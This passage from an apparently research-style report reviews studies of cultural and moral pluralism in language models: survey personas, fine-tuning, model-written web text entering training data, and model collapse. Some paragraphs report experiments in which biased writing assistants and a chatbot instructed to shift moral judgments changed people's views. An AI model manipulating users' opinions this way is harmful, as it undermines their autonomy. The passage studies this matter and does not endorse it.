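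However, the overall frequencies included reasons from the same stories that the researchers used for scoring. The gain therefore shows only that the method can match this forum's users, and the researchers did not report a cross-cultural test. A profile also contains labels without the reasoning behind them. If it lists "harmony", the model's interpretation determines what harmony requires and of whom, and a family in Kano might not recognize the result. The method also produces many separate verdicts, so a user who receives one reply would see only one of them.

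Survey answers can supply similar profiles for many more countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) turned individual World Values Survey respondents' answers to the values map's questions into short descriptions. A model then answered other survey questions as each of these people, and the researchers averaged the results. They tested models from the GPT-5.4, Gemini 3, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3 families on the United Kingdom and on nine countries near the edges of the map, including Ghana, Jordan and Colombia.

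For most combinations of model and country, these personas predicted average answers more accurately than a country name or a demographic description. The gains were largest for countries that are poorly represented in training data, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to a persona that already included a person's values made only a modest difference. The design needs one query per persona, but most of the benefit came from relatively few personas.

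The answers were still less varied than people's. Raising the temperature spreads them out but also pulls the average toward the middle of the scale. The researchers corrected this with a second adjustment:

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β × r_k)

Here p_k is the original probability of option k, r_k is its number on the scale, and T is the temperature. β is set to restore the original average. Suppose a model gives options 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 4%, 32% and 64%, for an average of 2.60. A temperature of 2 changes them to 13%, 36% and 51%, and the average falls to 2.38. The correction gives 6%, 28% and 66%, which restores the average and leaves slightly more variety than the original probabilities had.

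Abels and colleagues chose the temperature for each question using human answers to the other questions, and the adjusted answers came much closer to the variety of human answers. This is the broadest non-Western test of the designs here, but it covers fixed survey options. The method could estimate how many Ghanaians would affirm a duty to care for an ill parent, but not what they think the duty requires unless the survey asked.

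### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Developers can also train a model on survey answers directly. Czolgowski and Iyasele did this for the five groups that each of two models represented worst. They trained the models on questions unrelated to religion, then tested whether the models would answer the question about God's importance more like those groups. For the Polish model Bielik, the five groups were all American. After less than 15 minutes of training on one graphics processor, its average distance from them fell by 16.8%, and the distance fell for all five.

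But the groups the model represented worst were now older Chinese people, and none of the original five were still among the worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the training redistributed the bias instead of removing it. The examples also contained only each group's most common answer. If 55% of a group affirmed a duty and 45% denied it, the model would learn to affirm it every time. Such training can still reduce the distance between the model's answers and the full set of human answers, but the examples contain no evidence of the minority view.

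Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured what such training can cost. They fine-tuned six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on answers from the World Values Survey, using 20 respondents from each of 14 countries. They then described other respondents to the models by country, age, education and similar attributes, and compared the models' answers with those people's. Agreement rose for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but variety fell sharply:

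| Measure | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between answers for people from different countries, out of 100 | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 | 37.9 |
| Number of different options chosen | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 3.6 |
| Share of answers that match the most common human choice | 39–42% | 46–58% | 50% |

The first row compares people from different countries, so it doesn't measure disagreement within a culture. The second row suggests that this disagreement shrank too. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer loses the differences among Nigerians as well as those between Nigerians and Americans.

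The answer that the fine-tuned models shared wasn't always the one most people gave. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the models always answered "do not trust very much". Leaving American and Australian respondents out of the training data didn't prevent this uniformity, so Western answers alone can't explain it.

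Part of the trade-off may come from the way Zhang and colleagues measured agreement. Suppose 60% of a country's people affirm a duty and 40% deny it. A model that affirms it for a random 60% of the personas will agree with the individuals 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model that always affirms it will agree 60% of the time. Unless a person's description reveals which view they hold, the model that gives every persona the same answer will score higher. Wightman and colleagues found that country and 15 social characteristics left most of the variation between individuals unexplained, so a short description usually won't reveal it.

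The researchers offer another explanation, that training confines cultural information to a small part of the network. In most settings, fewer than 10% of the neurons most active on the survey questions before training were still among the most active afterwards. This fits their explanation, but they say it isn't rigorous evidence of a cause. They tested only supervised fine-tuning. A method that rewards a model for matching the share of people who gave each answer, rather than each person's answer, might keep more variety.

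### What better prompting can recover

These results support the general design rule that a system drawing its views from one model needs outside material to add views the model lacks. Better prompts or training on the model's own lists can only bring out views that were suppressed.

An objection is that models may already be able to state most of the views they leave out, in which case a developer needs a better prompt and can skip the expensive work of collecting opinions. The experiments by Fu and colleagues allow a partial test, because they compare an ordinary prompt, a prompt for many perspectives and training on the ValuePrism lists:

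| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt for many views | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.4 | 21.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.0 | 27.3 | 47.2 |

The prompt alone produced 13% to 35% of the improvement that training did. This seems to support using outside material, since GPT-4's lists were new to these models. But the training also taught them to write views in the form that the scoring program recognized, and a different prompt might have worked better. On the adapted OvertonBench, GPT-5.4 with a prompt did slightly better than every trained small model, so for American disagreements, prompting a strong model may be as effective as training a weak one. How much the instruction contributed is unclear, because there is no score for GPT-5.4 on an ordinary prompt.

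Prompting seems less adequate for societies that the training data represent poorly. Abels and colleagues found that naming a country brought models' answers only partly into line with its people's values, while descriptions based on respondents brought them closer. This doesn't prove that the models lacked the views, because the descriptions may have been better cues and may have helped mainly by showing which combinations of values people in Ghana hold.

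The boundary of a model's range is also less sharp than the rule suggests. A model gives some probability to almost any sentence, so with enough attempts it could produce a view absent from its training data. It could also combine familiar premises into a new position. But a developer can't tell from the output alone whether anyone in Society B holds that position. Developers therefore need people from Society B, even if the prompt succeeds, to reject invented views and correct the reasons.

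A direct test of whether a model needs material from Society B to cover that society's views would start with the longest list of views the model can produce through repeated prompting. The tester would then add 50 statements from people in Society B to one prompt and 50 from people in Society A to another. People from Society B who hadn't contributed statements would rate the coverage of all three answers. If only the statements from Society B raised coverage, the model needed material from that society. If both sets raised it equally, the likelier explanation would be that more text of any kind helps. None of the studies described here ran this comparison or measured how much of the range of disagreement within a particular non-Western society the model's answers covered.

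Repeated prompting is a sensible first step because it takes little effort. A developer can show the resulting list to people in the society, ask what is missing or wrong, and add their corrections to the prompt. The final answer needs another check, since a summary can leave out half of the views it was given.

The table compares the designs by their sources, costs and typical failures. "Survey answers" in the third column means that researchers tested responses to fixed questions, not how well a model covers a debate.

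| Design | Source of the views | Non-Western test | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for a list | The model itself | Survey answers | One or more queries | Two familiar sides |
| ValuePrism and Kaleido | GPT-4 | None | Generating and checking a dataset | GPT-4's omissions carry over |
| Overton reinforcement learning | ValuePrism, with additions by a model | None | Training, then one query | Views outside the list earn almost nothing |
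| Modular Pluralism | Community texts and the summarizing model | Survey answers | Text for each community, several models per question | The summary loses views |
| Dynamic Moral Profiling | Values in Reddit users' reasons | None | Many human judgments and queries | Labels without local reasons |
| Calibrated personas | Individual survey respondents | Survey answers | Survey data, one query per persona | No views beyond the questionnaire |
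| Fine-tuning on survey answers | Survey respondents or each group's top answer | Survey answers | Survey data, short training | Nearly everyone gets the same answer |

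## Tracing model-written moral text into training data

Suppose a developer releases one of these systems and its answers on care homes mostly present Society A's views. The worry is that these answers will shape what later models present as the whole debate, even to readers in Society B. For this to happen, people would have to adopt what the model writes, and someone would have to publish it. Crawlers would have to collect the pages, and developers' filters would have to keep them. The text or its influence would also have to reach Society B's language, and a later model would have to learn from it.

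Some model-written text is lost at each step between a model's answer and a training corpus. In an invented example, a model answers the care home question 1,000 times. In 300 cases the user writes something based on the model's list of views, 30 of those users publish the result, and 6 of the published pages reach a training corpus. Those six pages would make little difference in English, but they would make up about 23% of the pages on the question in a language that had only 20 others.

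Model-written text can also reach training data without going through every step. A company can publish unedited generated articles, and a developer can train a model directly on another model's answers, as users of the Alpaca dataset do.

### What people take over from a model

The best-known experiment on this link concerns culture and style, not moral argument. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had lived in their country all their lives. Everyone wrote four short texts in English, one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indian and 29 of the American participants, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

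Suggestions made up 53% of the text in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans'. With suggestions, the average similarity between essays from the two countries rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a measure that is 1 for texts with the same meaning. A classifier that guessed the writer's country was right 91% of the time without suggestions and 84% with them. On the leave emails alone, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%, hardly better than always guessing "India".

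The Indian participants' essays also lost detail when written with suggestions. One person who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family. Essays written with suggestions tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which could describe many festivals. Descriptions of biryani lost their regional recipes and side dishes and gained phrases such as "rich flavors". A list of moral views can lose detail in a similar way if it includes a duty but omits the reason for it.

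The choice of subject changed less. Sushi was the favourite food in three of the 36 Indian essays with suggestions and in none of the 24 without. Christmas was the favourite festival in about one in seven essays with suggestions and one in eight without, although the model always suggested it first.

The effects supporting the title's claim about direction are small. Suggestions moved Indian essays toward unaided American ones (effect size 0.22) and American essays toward unaided Indian ones (0.12), so part of the change was a general convergence. The significance tests also treated every pair of essays as independent, although each essay appeared in many pairs, so the results are less certain than the tests indicate.

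Later work supports the general finding but doesn't repeat the experiment exactly. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, cite a study by Gao and colleagues in which Indian participants again accepted more suggestions than Americans. In their own experiment, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote emails to a supervisor in their own languages. Each wrote one email unaided, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic draft. The researchers counted markers of the indirect style per 100 words:

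| Participants | Change with the direct draft | Change with the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 3.70 | 0.23 |
| American | 0.53 | 4.90 |

The table gives the size of each change, regardless of direction. People's writing changed most when the draft's style was foreign to them, partly because more than 85% of the words in the final emails, on average, came from the draft. Someone who sends a draft almost unedited adopts its style, which is a bigger change when that style is unfamiliar. The effects are probably smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers picked the most contrasting drafts and analysed only people who opened both (97% of the Japanese participants but 64% of the Americans). In the experiment, Americans adopted a Japanese style as readily as Japanese participants adopted an American one, so any drift toward Western style must come from what models write by default.

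### From style to opinions

Experiments on opinions come closer to moral text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let a random 55 of them use GPT-4o mini as they wished. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users of the model than among people who wrote without it. Participants chose how much to use the model, so people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. If the model did cause the difference, it spread a way of laying out the question rather than a verdict, as the export claim predicts.

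Abdulhai and colleagues also had three newer models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had concluded that America might not be ready for the cars. When asked only to correct the grammar, a Claude Haiku model added that the country should wait until it could "truly reap their advantages". When asked for general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%. Their versions relied more on statistics and logic, and less on personal experience, than the students' originals. The same kind of edit to an essay on care homes might replace "she raised you" with a figure on caregiver stress, changing the framing even if the conclusion stayed the same.

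Deliberately biased assistants can change opinions too. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The views participants expressed in their texts and in a survey afterwards moved toward the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

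Model-written moral text may keep influencing people after they have read it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. Their judgments changed, and the change was larger two weeks later. People whose views have shifted this way may later write about them unaided, and no detector would connect that text with a model.

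These experiments concern styles and positions, but the export claim requires that people come to treat a model's list of views as complete. A researcher could test this by asking people in Society B to name every reasonable view on care homes, showing half of them a model's answer, and asking everyone again two weeks later. If those who read the answer stopped mentioning the eldest son's duty, they would have adopted the model's range of views.

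*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made the writing more uniform but left its core content the same. If that holds for moral writing, the views may stay the same, but the framing might still change, because an essay can keep its conclusion and lose the reasons for it.

### How much of the web models now write

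Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, best measure how much model-written text people publish online. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. In the last snapshot, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and after that by 8.1 points a year.

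| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
| On the least central sites | 27.5% |

A site is central if many other well-linked sites link to it. Of the six groups, the most central includes Wikimedia and the European Union, while the least central is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. The two least central groups hold about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the growth.

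These figures correct for the mistakes of AI detectors. In its simplest form, the correction is:

true share = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI text that it flags, and f is the share of human text that it flags by mistake. Visokay and colleagues estimated f from snapshots made before 2022, when almost every flag must have been a mistake, and s from collections of texts of known origin. Their full model also lets both rates vary with the kind of page and combines two detectors for pages that contain English.

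The correction is much less reliable for other languages, where it relies on a single detector that caught only 36% of the AI text in a multilingual test set. If that detector flags 7% of pages and its false positive rate f is 1%, the corrected share is 0.06/0.353, or 17%. With the same flag rate and f, the share is only 10% in a language where the detector actually catches 60% of AI text. The test set contained output from models of about 2023, and more than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages that none of the validation sets covered. The figure of 17.0% is therefore a rough average and can't be applied to Hausa or Bengali.

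The study also didn't sort pages by subject, so its figure of a quarter of all pages may not hold for moral writing. A roofing contractor's generated page, for example, adds nothing to the debate on care homes. A sermon that a model has polished counts as AI-edited even if every view in it is the preacher's. The sample leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, anything behind a login and much of social media, where many families presumably discuss care homes. The study shows that a great deal of model-written text gets published, but it doesn't show which moral views that text contains.

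Published text shows some of the flattening that the experiments found. According to *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), research abstracts written since language models spread contain weaker traces of their authors' native languages than earlier abstracts do. Having a model rewrite the abstracts weakened the traces further, by more than the difference between the two periods.

### What developers' filters keep

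Visokay and colleagues point out that the most widely used models are trained on filtered Common Crawl text. The filters may not remove text that models wrote. When Hugging Face built its FineWeb dataset from Common Crawl in 2024, its researchers counted phrases typical of ChatGPT and found a steep rise in the newer crawls. Small models trained on those crawls performed no worse, so the researchers had little reason to remove the pages. For an educational version of the dataset, they kept only pages that scored well with a classifier trained on a Llama model's ratings. A filter like this may favour the clear, impersonal exposition that models tend to produce.

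A developer could use a detector to remove AI text, but the error rates in the web study show that this would achieve little outside English. A detector that catches 36% of non-English AI text would lower the AI-written share of non-English pages from 17% to about 12%, even if it never removed a human-written page by mistake.

Filtering with a detector would also remove human pages unevenly. In the crawls from before 2022, the main detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages but 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. These false alarms seem to come from site templates rather than from the writing. A developer who used the detector as a filter would still lose more than a quarter of the human-written bilingual pages, including some from multilingual societies such as Nigeria and India. Using only text from before 2022 would exclude most AI text, but also every argument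 people have made since.

### How the text crosses languages

Machine translation is one way text passes from English into other languages. The position paper *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Thompson and colleagues as evidence that a substantial portion of multilingual web text is machine-translated. It also describes how machine translation systems favour common forms, for example by too often translating the English "president" into French as the masculine *président*. In another study it cites, machine translations stayed closer to the original's sentence structure than human translations did.

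This evidence concerns grammar, but moral framing could survive translation in a similar way. A human translator adapting an American advice column for readers in Kano might notice that "your right to your own life" sounds odd as the opening consideration. A translation system has no instruction to replace it, so the translated page would add an American range of views to the Hausa part of a corpus.

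Translation isn't necessary, however, because models write directly in many languages. GPT-4o mini's answers on divorce and abortion hardly changed with the language of the prompt, so a columnist who asks in Hindi for a list of views may get much the same list as one who asks in English. A multilingual model may also apply what it learned from English pages when it answers in Hindi, even if those pages have no Hindi version.

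In the web study, AI text on pages that mix English with another language grew by 2.7 points a year until January 2025 and by 9.2 points a year afterwards, the sharpest acceleration of any language group. Some of these pages may be translations and others may be written by bilingual people using an assistant, but the study can't separate the two.

### What a later model learns

DeepSeek wrote in 2025 that some web pages in its V3 model's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. The company was discussing knowledge and reasoning ability, not moral views. The effect on opinions is better established in post-training, since Bhatia and colleagues found that small models adopted the stances of the model-written examples they were trained on.

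A model in 2027 might list only Society A's views when someone asks about care homes in Society B's language. It could have learned that list from AI-written pages, from English text written by people, or from example answers used in post-training.

None of the studies described here follows moral views all the way from model output into training data. Separate studies have measured style in emails, opinions on policy and the share of AI text on the web, and multiplying their results would not give the size of that transfer. The evidence is weakest on the moral content of the published text. Nobody can tell from the 24% figure whether model-written pages on family duty contain fewer or different views than human-written ones.

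A dataset that closed this gap would follow the same questions through every stage:

| Stage | What researchers would record |
|---|---|
| Before writing | The views each participant considers reasonable |
| Model's draft | The views in it, the reasons for each and the opposing sides |
| Finished text | Which views and reasons the writer kept, added or removed |
| Filtering | Whether the text passes the filters of a public training dataset |
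| Translation | Whether each view keeps its reasons in the new language |
| Later model | Coverage and framing, judged by people in each society |

Random assignment would make the results much easier to interpret. Researchers could randomly give each writer in Society B a draft with their own society's views, a draft with Society A's views, or no draft. They would train copies of one small model on the three sets of texts, with everything else the same. If the copy trained on texts from the Society A drafts covered less of Society B's debate than the other copies, the drafts would be the cause. The researchers could run the texts through a public dataset's filters themselves instead of publishing them, which would lose some realism but avoid adding skewed pages to the web.

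Researchers could get the missing evidence on real pages from the Common Crawl archive. They would collect pages about caring for parents from before 2022 and from each year since, then have local readers code the views in them. The existing sample of 5.1 million pages is too small. If one page in 10,000 discusses the subject, the sample contains about 510 such pages, or seven per snapshot across all languages. A targeted search in a few languages would find many more. It could start with Hausa or Bengali, where a small number of generated pages could change the balance of views most.

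## Estimating what repeated training does to moral variety

Once model-written pages are in a training corpus, the next model learns from them and writes pages that a later model may learn from. Nobody has followed moral views through several rounds of this process, but researchers have repeatedly trained small models on model-written text and analyzed simplified versions of the process mathematically. Their results, together with some arithmetic, give a rough idea of what could happen to Society B's views on care homes.

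### How rare views disappear by chance

*Model collapse* is the loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on model-written text. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that rare content disappears in this process.

Rare content can disappear even if nothing works against it. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, compares this *drift* to population genetics, where a rare gene variant can die out simply because its few carriers happen to leave no offspring. If a word has a share p of the text and a model writes M new words at random from what it learned, the chance that the word is missing from the new text is:

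(1 − p)^M

The same formula works for moral views if each page expresses one view. Suppose the eldest son's duty appears on 1% of pages about care homes, and a model reproduces this share. If the model writes 200 pages, there is a 13% chance that none of them mentions the duty. If it writes 20,000, the chance is practically zero. The expected share stays at 1% in every round, but a view that drops out cannot return if the next model learns only from the new pages. Drift is therefore a much greater danger in a language with few pages on the subject.

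Drift can also determine which side of a disagreement survives. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, repeatedly trained a very small model on logical expressions such as "not (True and False)", which a program can check. Five of their runs began with equal numbers of true and false expressions. Within ten rounds, one run had moved quickly toward only true expressions, another toward only false ones, and a third slowly toward true ones. The other two had stayed balanced.

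### How much fresh human text helps

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, reviewed what the makers of the Llama, GPT and Phi models have published about their training. They concluded that developers most likely keep some of the old training text, add new text from the web and limit the total amount.

Briesch and colleagues compared several ways of assembling the data over 50 rounds. They measured variety by how many changes it takes, on average, to turn one expression into another:

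| Training data in each round | Loss of variety |
|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | 100% (by round 39) |
| Equal parts of the original data and every model's output | 30% |
| Growing dataset, 0–1% of additions fresh | 36% |
| Growing dataset, 10% of additions fresh | 22% |
| Growing dataset, 25% of additions fresh | 11% |

They concluded that fresh data slows the loss but can't stop it. But according to *Technohybridism* (2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found, in 2024, that models avoid collapse when model-written data accumulate alongside real data instead of replacing them. Both findings can be true, since a model may stop getting worse and still produce less variety than it did at the start. The percentages in the table come mostly from single runs on artificial expressions, so they can't be used to estimate how fast moral views would disappear.

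The loss may also be hard to notice. When the small model learned only from its predecessor's output, every expression it wrote was true by round 6, so its quality seemed to improve while its variety fell. The number of different expressions held steady at first even though they were becoming more alike, so counting them would have missed the early decline.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found a similar delay, with gender bias rising before general knowledge fell. They had a small Qwen model write biographies of people in 28 professions and trained it on them, repeating the process for five rounds. They scored the gap between men and women in how reliably the model recognised a person's profession. In one version, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round, while the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. By the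 fifth round, the gap score was 19.4 and the knowledge score had fallen from 42 to 32. In another version, the gap score rose to 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5. The evidence is therefore better for an early increase in bias than for a steady one. A corpus could similarly lose much of a moral view while its text still seemed fluent and accurate.

### What publishers and filters select

People and software choose which model-written texts to publish and which to keep for training. Riis calls publication *descriptive* if it only passes on what models tend to write. In his mathematical model, text published this way loses its longer-range structure until a model with a short memory could have written it just as well. Publication is *normative* if it rewards qualities such as correctness or novelty, which can preserve some of the deeper structure.

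Preserving structure doesn't necessarily preserve variety, though. Riis demonstrated both processes with a simple model that predicts each word of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction from the two before it. Without a filter, rare word sequences vanished and the text became more generic. A filter that favoured sequences the model could continue kept the text closer to the original's three-word patterns but made it more repetitive.

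A program can check a proof or code, but no such test exists for an essay on what children owe their parents. Riis notes that selecting open-ended prose may instead reinforce existing social or editorial preferences, so the outcome depends on whose preferences they are. Suppose 30% of the pages that models and people write about care homes present Society B's views, and the rest present Society A's. If editors and filters keep all of B's pages but only half of A's, B's share rises to 46%. If they keep all of A's and half of B's, it falls to 18%. In either case, the people responsible may sincerely believe they are selecting for quality.

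### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 60% of human-written text on care homes comes from Society A and 40% from Society B. Each society has four equally common views, and the two societies share none, so each of A's views makes up 15% of the text and each of B's makes up 10%.

*Shannon entropy* measures the variety of such a mixture:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of each view, and H is in bits. Eight equally common views give 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which view a page expresses. A single view gives 0 bits. The human text in the example has 2.97 bits. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the *effective number* of views, so this text is about as varied as one with 7.8 equally common views.

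Now let a model write a quarter of the new text, close to the share of web pages with AI text that Visokay and colleagues estimated for August 2026. If the model always repeats one A view, that view's share becomes 0.75 × 15% + 25%, or about 36%. The other A views fall to 11.25% each and the B views to 7.5% each. The table compares this with two kinds of pluralistic output:

| What the model writes | Total variety (bits) | Effective number of views | Variety within A (bits) | B's share |
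|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.97 | 7.8 | 2.00 | 40% |
| One A view | 2.72 | 6.6 | 1.76 | 30% |
| All four A views equally | 2.88 | 7.4 | 2.00 | 30% |
| Both societies' views in proportion | 2.97 | 7.8 | 2.00 | 40% |

Pluralistic output from Society A alone restores all the variety within A, but B's share is still only 30%. The total hides this. Because the societies share no views, the total can be split into parts:

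H = H_between + s_A × H_A + s_B × H_B

H_between is the variety in the two societies' shares of the text, s_A and s_B are those shares, and H_A and H_B are the variety within each society. The model that repeats one view lowers the total by 0.26 bits, of which 0.17 come from less variety within A and 0.09 from the shift toward A. Presenting all four A views recovers the 0.17. A developer who tracked only the total would conclude that pluralistic output had recovered about two-thirds of the loss, although Society B had gained nothing.

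The societies in this report's earlier example shared some views. A model that presented only A's debate would repeat those shared views, so only the views unique to B would lose share. Each of those would still lose a quarter of its share.

A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less text. If the model's pages are added to the web, the amount of text by people in Society B stays the same, and a later model can still learn their views from it. A fall from 40% to 30% is therefore more likely to make B's views less prominent in a model's answers than to make the model unable to state them.

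### What happens in later rounds

If every later model also writes only A's views and people write as they did before, B's share of the new text stays at 30% rather than falling further.

The share can even recover. If the next model instead reproduces its training text in proportion, B's share of the following round is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 30%, or 37.5%, and it continues to climb toward 40%. If each model presents B's views only half as often as they occur in its training text, B's share settles at about 34%, because three-quarters of the text in each round is still human-written.

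This protection depends on people continuing to write as before. *Technohybridism* distinguishes the technical loop of retraining from a social loop, in which people and institutions decide which model-derived language persists. The social loop can change a community's language even if nobody retrains a model.

Suppose models write only A's views, and after each round B's share of human writing moves a tenth of the way toward B's share of all new text. After ten rounds, B's views make up 31% of human writing and 23% of all new text, and both shares continue to fall. So if people imitate the models even modestly, new human writing no longer keeps B's share above a fixed minimum.

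People could also react the opposite way, by writing more about what the models leave out. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026) considers both possibilities for Hakka, a Chinese language spoken by a minority in Taiwan and elsewhere. Poor support from AI tools may lead speakers to switch to another language and write less in Hakka, but AI help could also increase writing in a minority language without making that writing much less varied. The paper treats existing studies as evidence that a decline is plausible, not as proof that it is happening.

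### Evidence of a loop between people and models

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that models and their users reinforce each other's beliefs until the alternatives are marginal or gone. In their mathematical model, a group of people consults one language model, which learns from them. The people don't realise that the model's opinion is partly their own, so they count the same evidence twice. The group becomes certain of a wrong answer if:

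(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much the model trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the model. A trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own. With 100 people, the group passes the threshold if both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. But the formula assumes that people never talk to each other and that they are estimating a quantity with a correct value. Neither assumption holds for families discussing care homes, so the formula shows how a loop could amplify itself but can't be used to predict when moral views would converge.

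The researchers also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small GPT model repeatedly consulted another copy that summarised their opinions. On all four topics, the opinions ended up close together near one extreme. But copies of one model with no outside experience are a poor substitute for people.

Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with OpenAI's models over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree and selected those about morality, politics or religion. They counted messages as more diverse when two randomly chosen concepts tended to be farther apart in the tree. If a loop exists, diversity should decline over time, and the trend should turn downward when OpenAI introduces a version trained on newer human data.

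Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, the trend turned downward at all three version changes that the researchers could test. To check whether this was simply because different people were using the service, they followed the most active 1% of users. All six variants of this analysis showed a decline, but it was statistically significant in only two, and not in the main one (p = 0.07).

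A feedback loop could explain these results, but so could other things. A new version may be better at certain tasks, so people may use it for a narrower set of requests. The messages also show what people asked about, not necessarily what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomized experiments with people. Even a confirmed decline in diversity would not show that one society's views were replacing another's, because Qiu and colleagues did not compare societies.

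### Languages with little text

In *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue that model collapse will affect communities with little online text and little money first and most severely. These communities' views are already rare in training data, which makes them easier to lose. Generated text also costs little to produce, so the amount of it in a language may depend mainly on how many people speak the language, while the amount of human-written text depends more on their resources. A poor community would then have less model-written text than a rich one, but that text would make up a larger share of everything written in its language.

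The average across languages could hide this. If models present only Society A's views and write a quarter of new text overall but half in Society B's language, half of the new text B's readers find in their own language will reflect A's views. If communities publish no generated text, their language may become a smaller part of the training corpus, but publishing it may "poison" their own data.

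The evidence that small languages already have a larger proportion of generated text is weak. The web study by Visokay and colleagues suggests the opposite on average, but it can't show whether that holds for particular languages. Jarvis and colleagues also ran a small test with GPT-2, a 2019 model. They added generated sentences in several languages to human ones and measured how predictable the mixture was to the model. The languages became more alike, and Swedish and Polish changed the most. But both languages have plenty of online text, and more predictable sentences don't necessarily express fewer views. The researchers describe the result as preliminary.

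They also discuss reasons for doubt. Models may stabilise after a few rounds if they have enough real data. People usually choose the language in which a model writes, so a small language won't disappear from the output as easily as a rare word might. If every language had the same proportion of generated text, large languages might even suffer first. Schaeffer and colleagues have suggested that developers could train trillions of models before anyone noticed a collapse. Jarvis and colleagues reply that this assumes plenty of data, which many communities don't have. The formula for drift supports their reply, because a rare view is much more likely to disappear when there are few pages.

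### Whether several different models help

The worked example has one model, but the web contains text from many companies' models. Vu and colleagues found that models trained on one another's output can learn concepts missing from their own data, while becoming more alike on the tasks they share. Learning from other models' output could help preserve Society B's views. Suppose two models each write an eighth of the new text, one presenting A's views and the other B's. B's share would then be 0.75 × 40% + 12.5%, or 42.5%, and other models could learn B's views from the second model's text. Models would learn less from one another if they were trained mainly on the same sources, and many developers have used the same web crawls, books and encyclopedia articles.

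In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether using several models slows collapse. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models and trained the models on their pooled output for ten rounds. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted the original text. A single model did best at first, but a group of four did best over all ten rounds. With models nearly three times as large, a group of 16 did best. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round helped, especially with only one model, but several models still did better in the long run.

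The test supports the idea that variety among models protects against collapse, but the models differed only in which random portion of the text they received, not in which communities they represented. A model can also predict Wikipedia well without covering a society's moral disagreements.

Hodel and West also use an effective number of models. Four models that write equal amounts of text count as four. If one of them wrote 90% of the text and the others shared the rest, the effective number would be only about 1.5. Even that overstates the variety if the models express the same views, as the lists collected by Wigler and Tsfasman suggest they often do. More companies would therefore do little for Society B unless some of their models presented B's views, as designs that draw on several societies try to do.

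### More varied claims, still mostly from English sources

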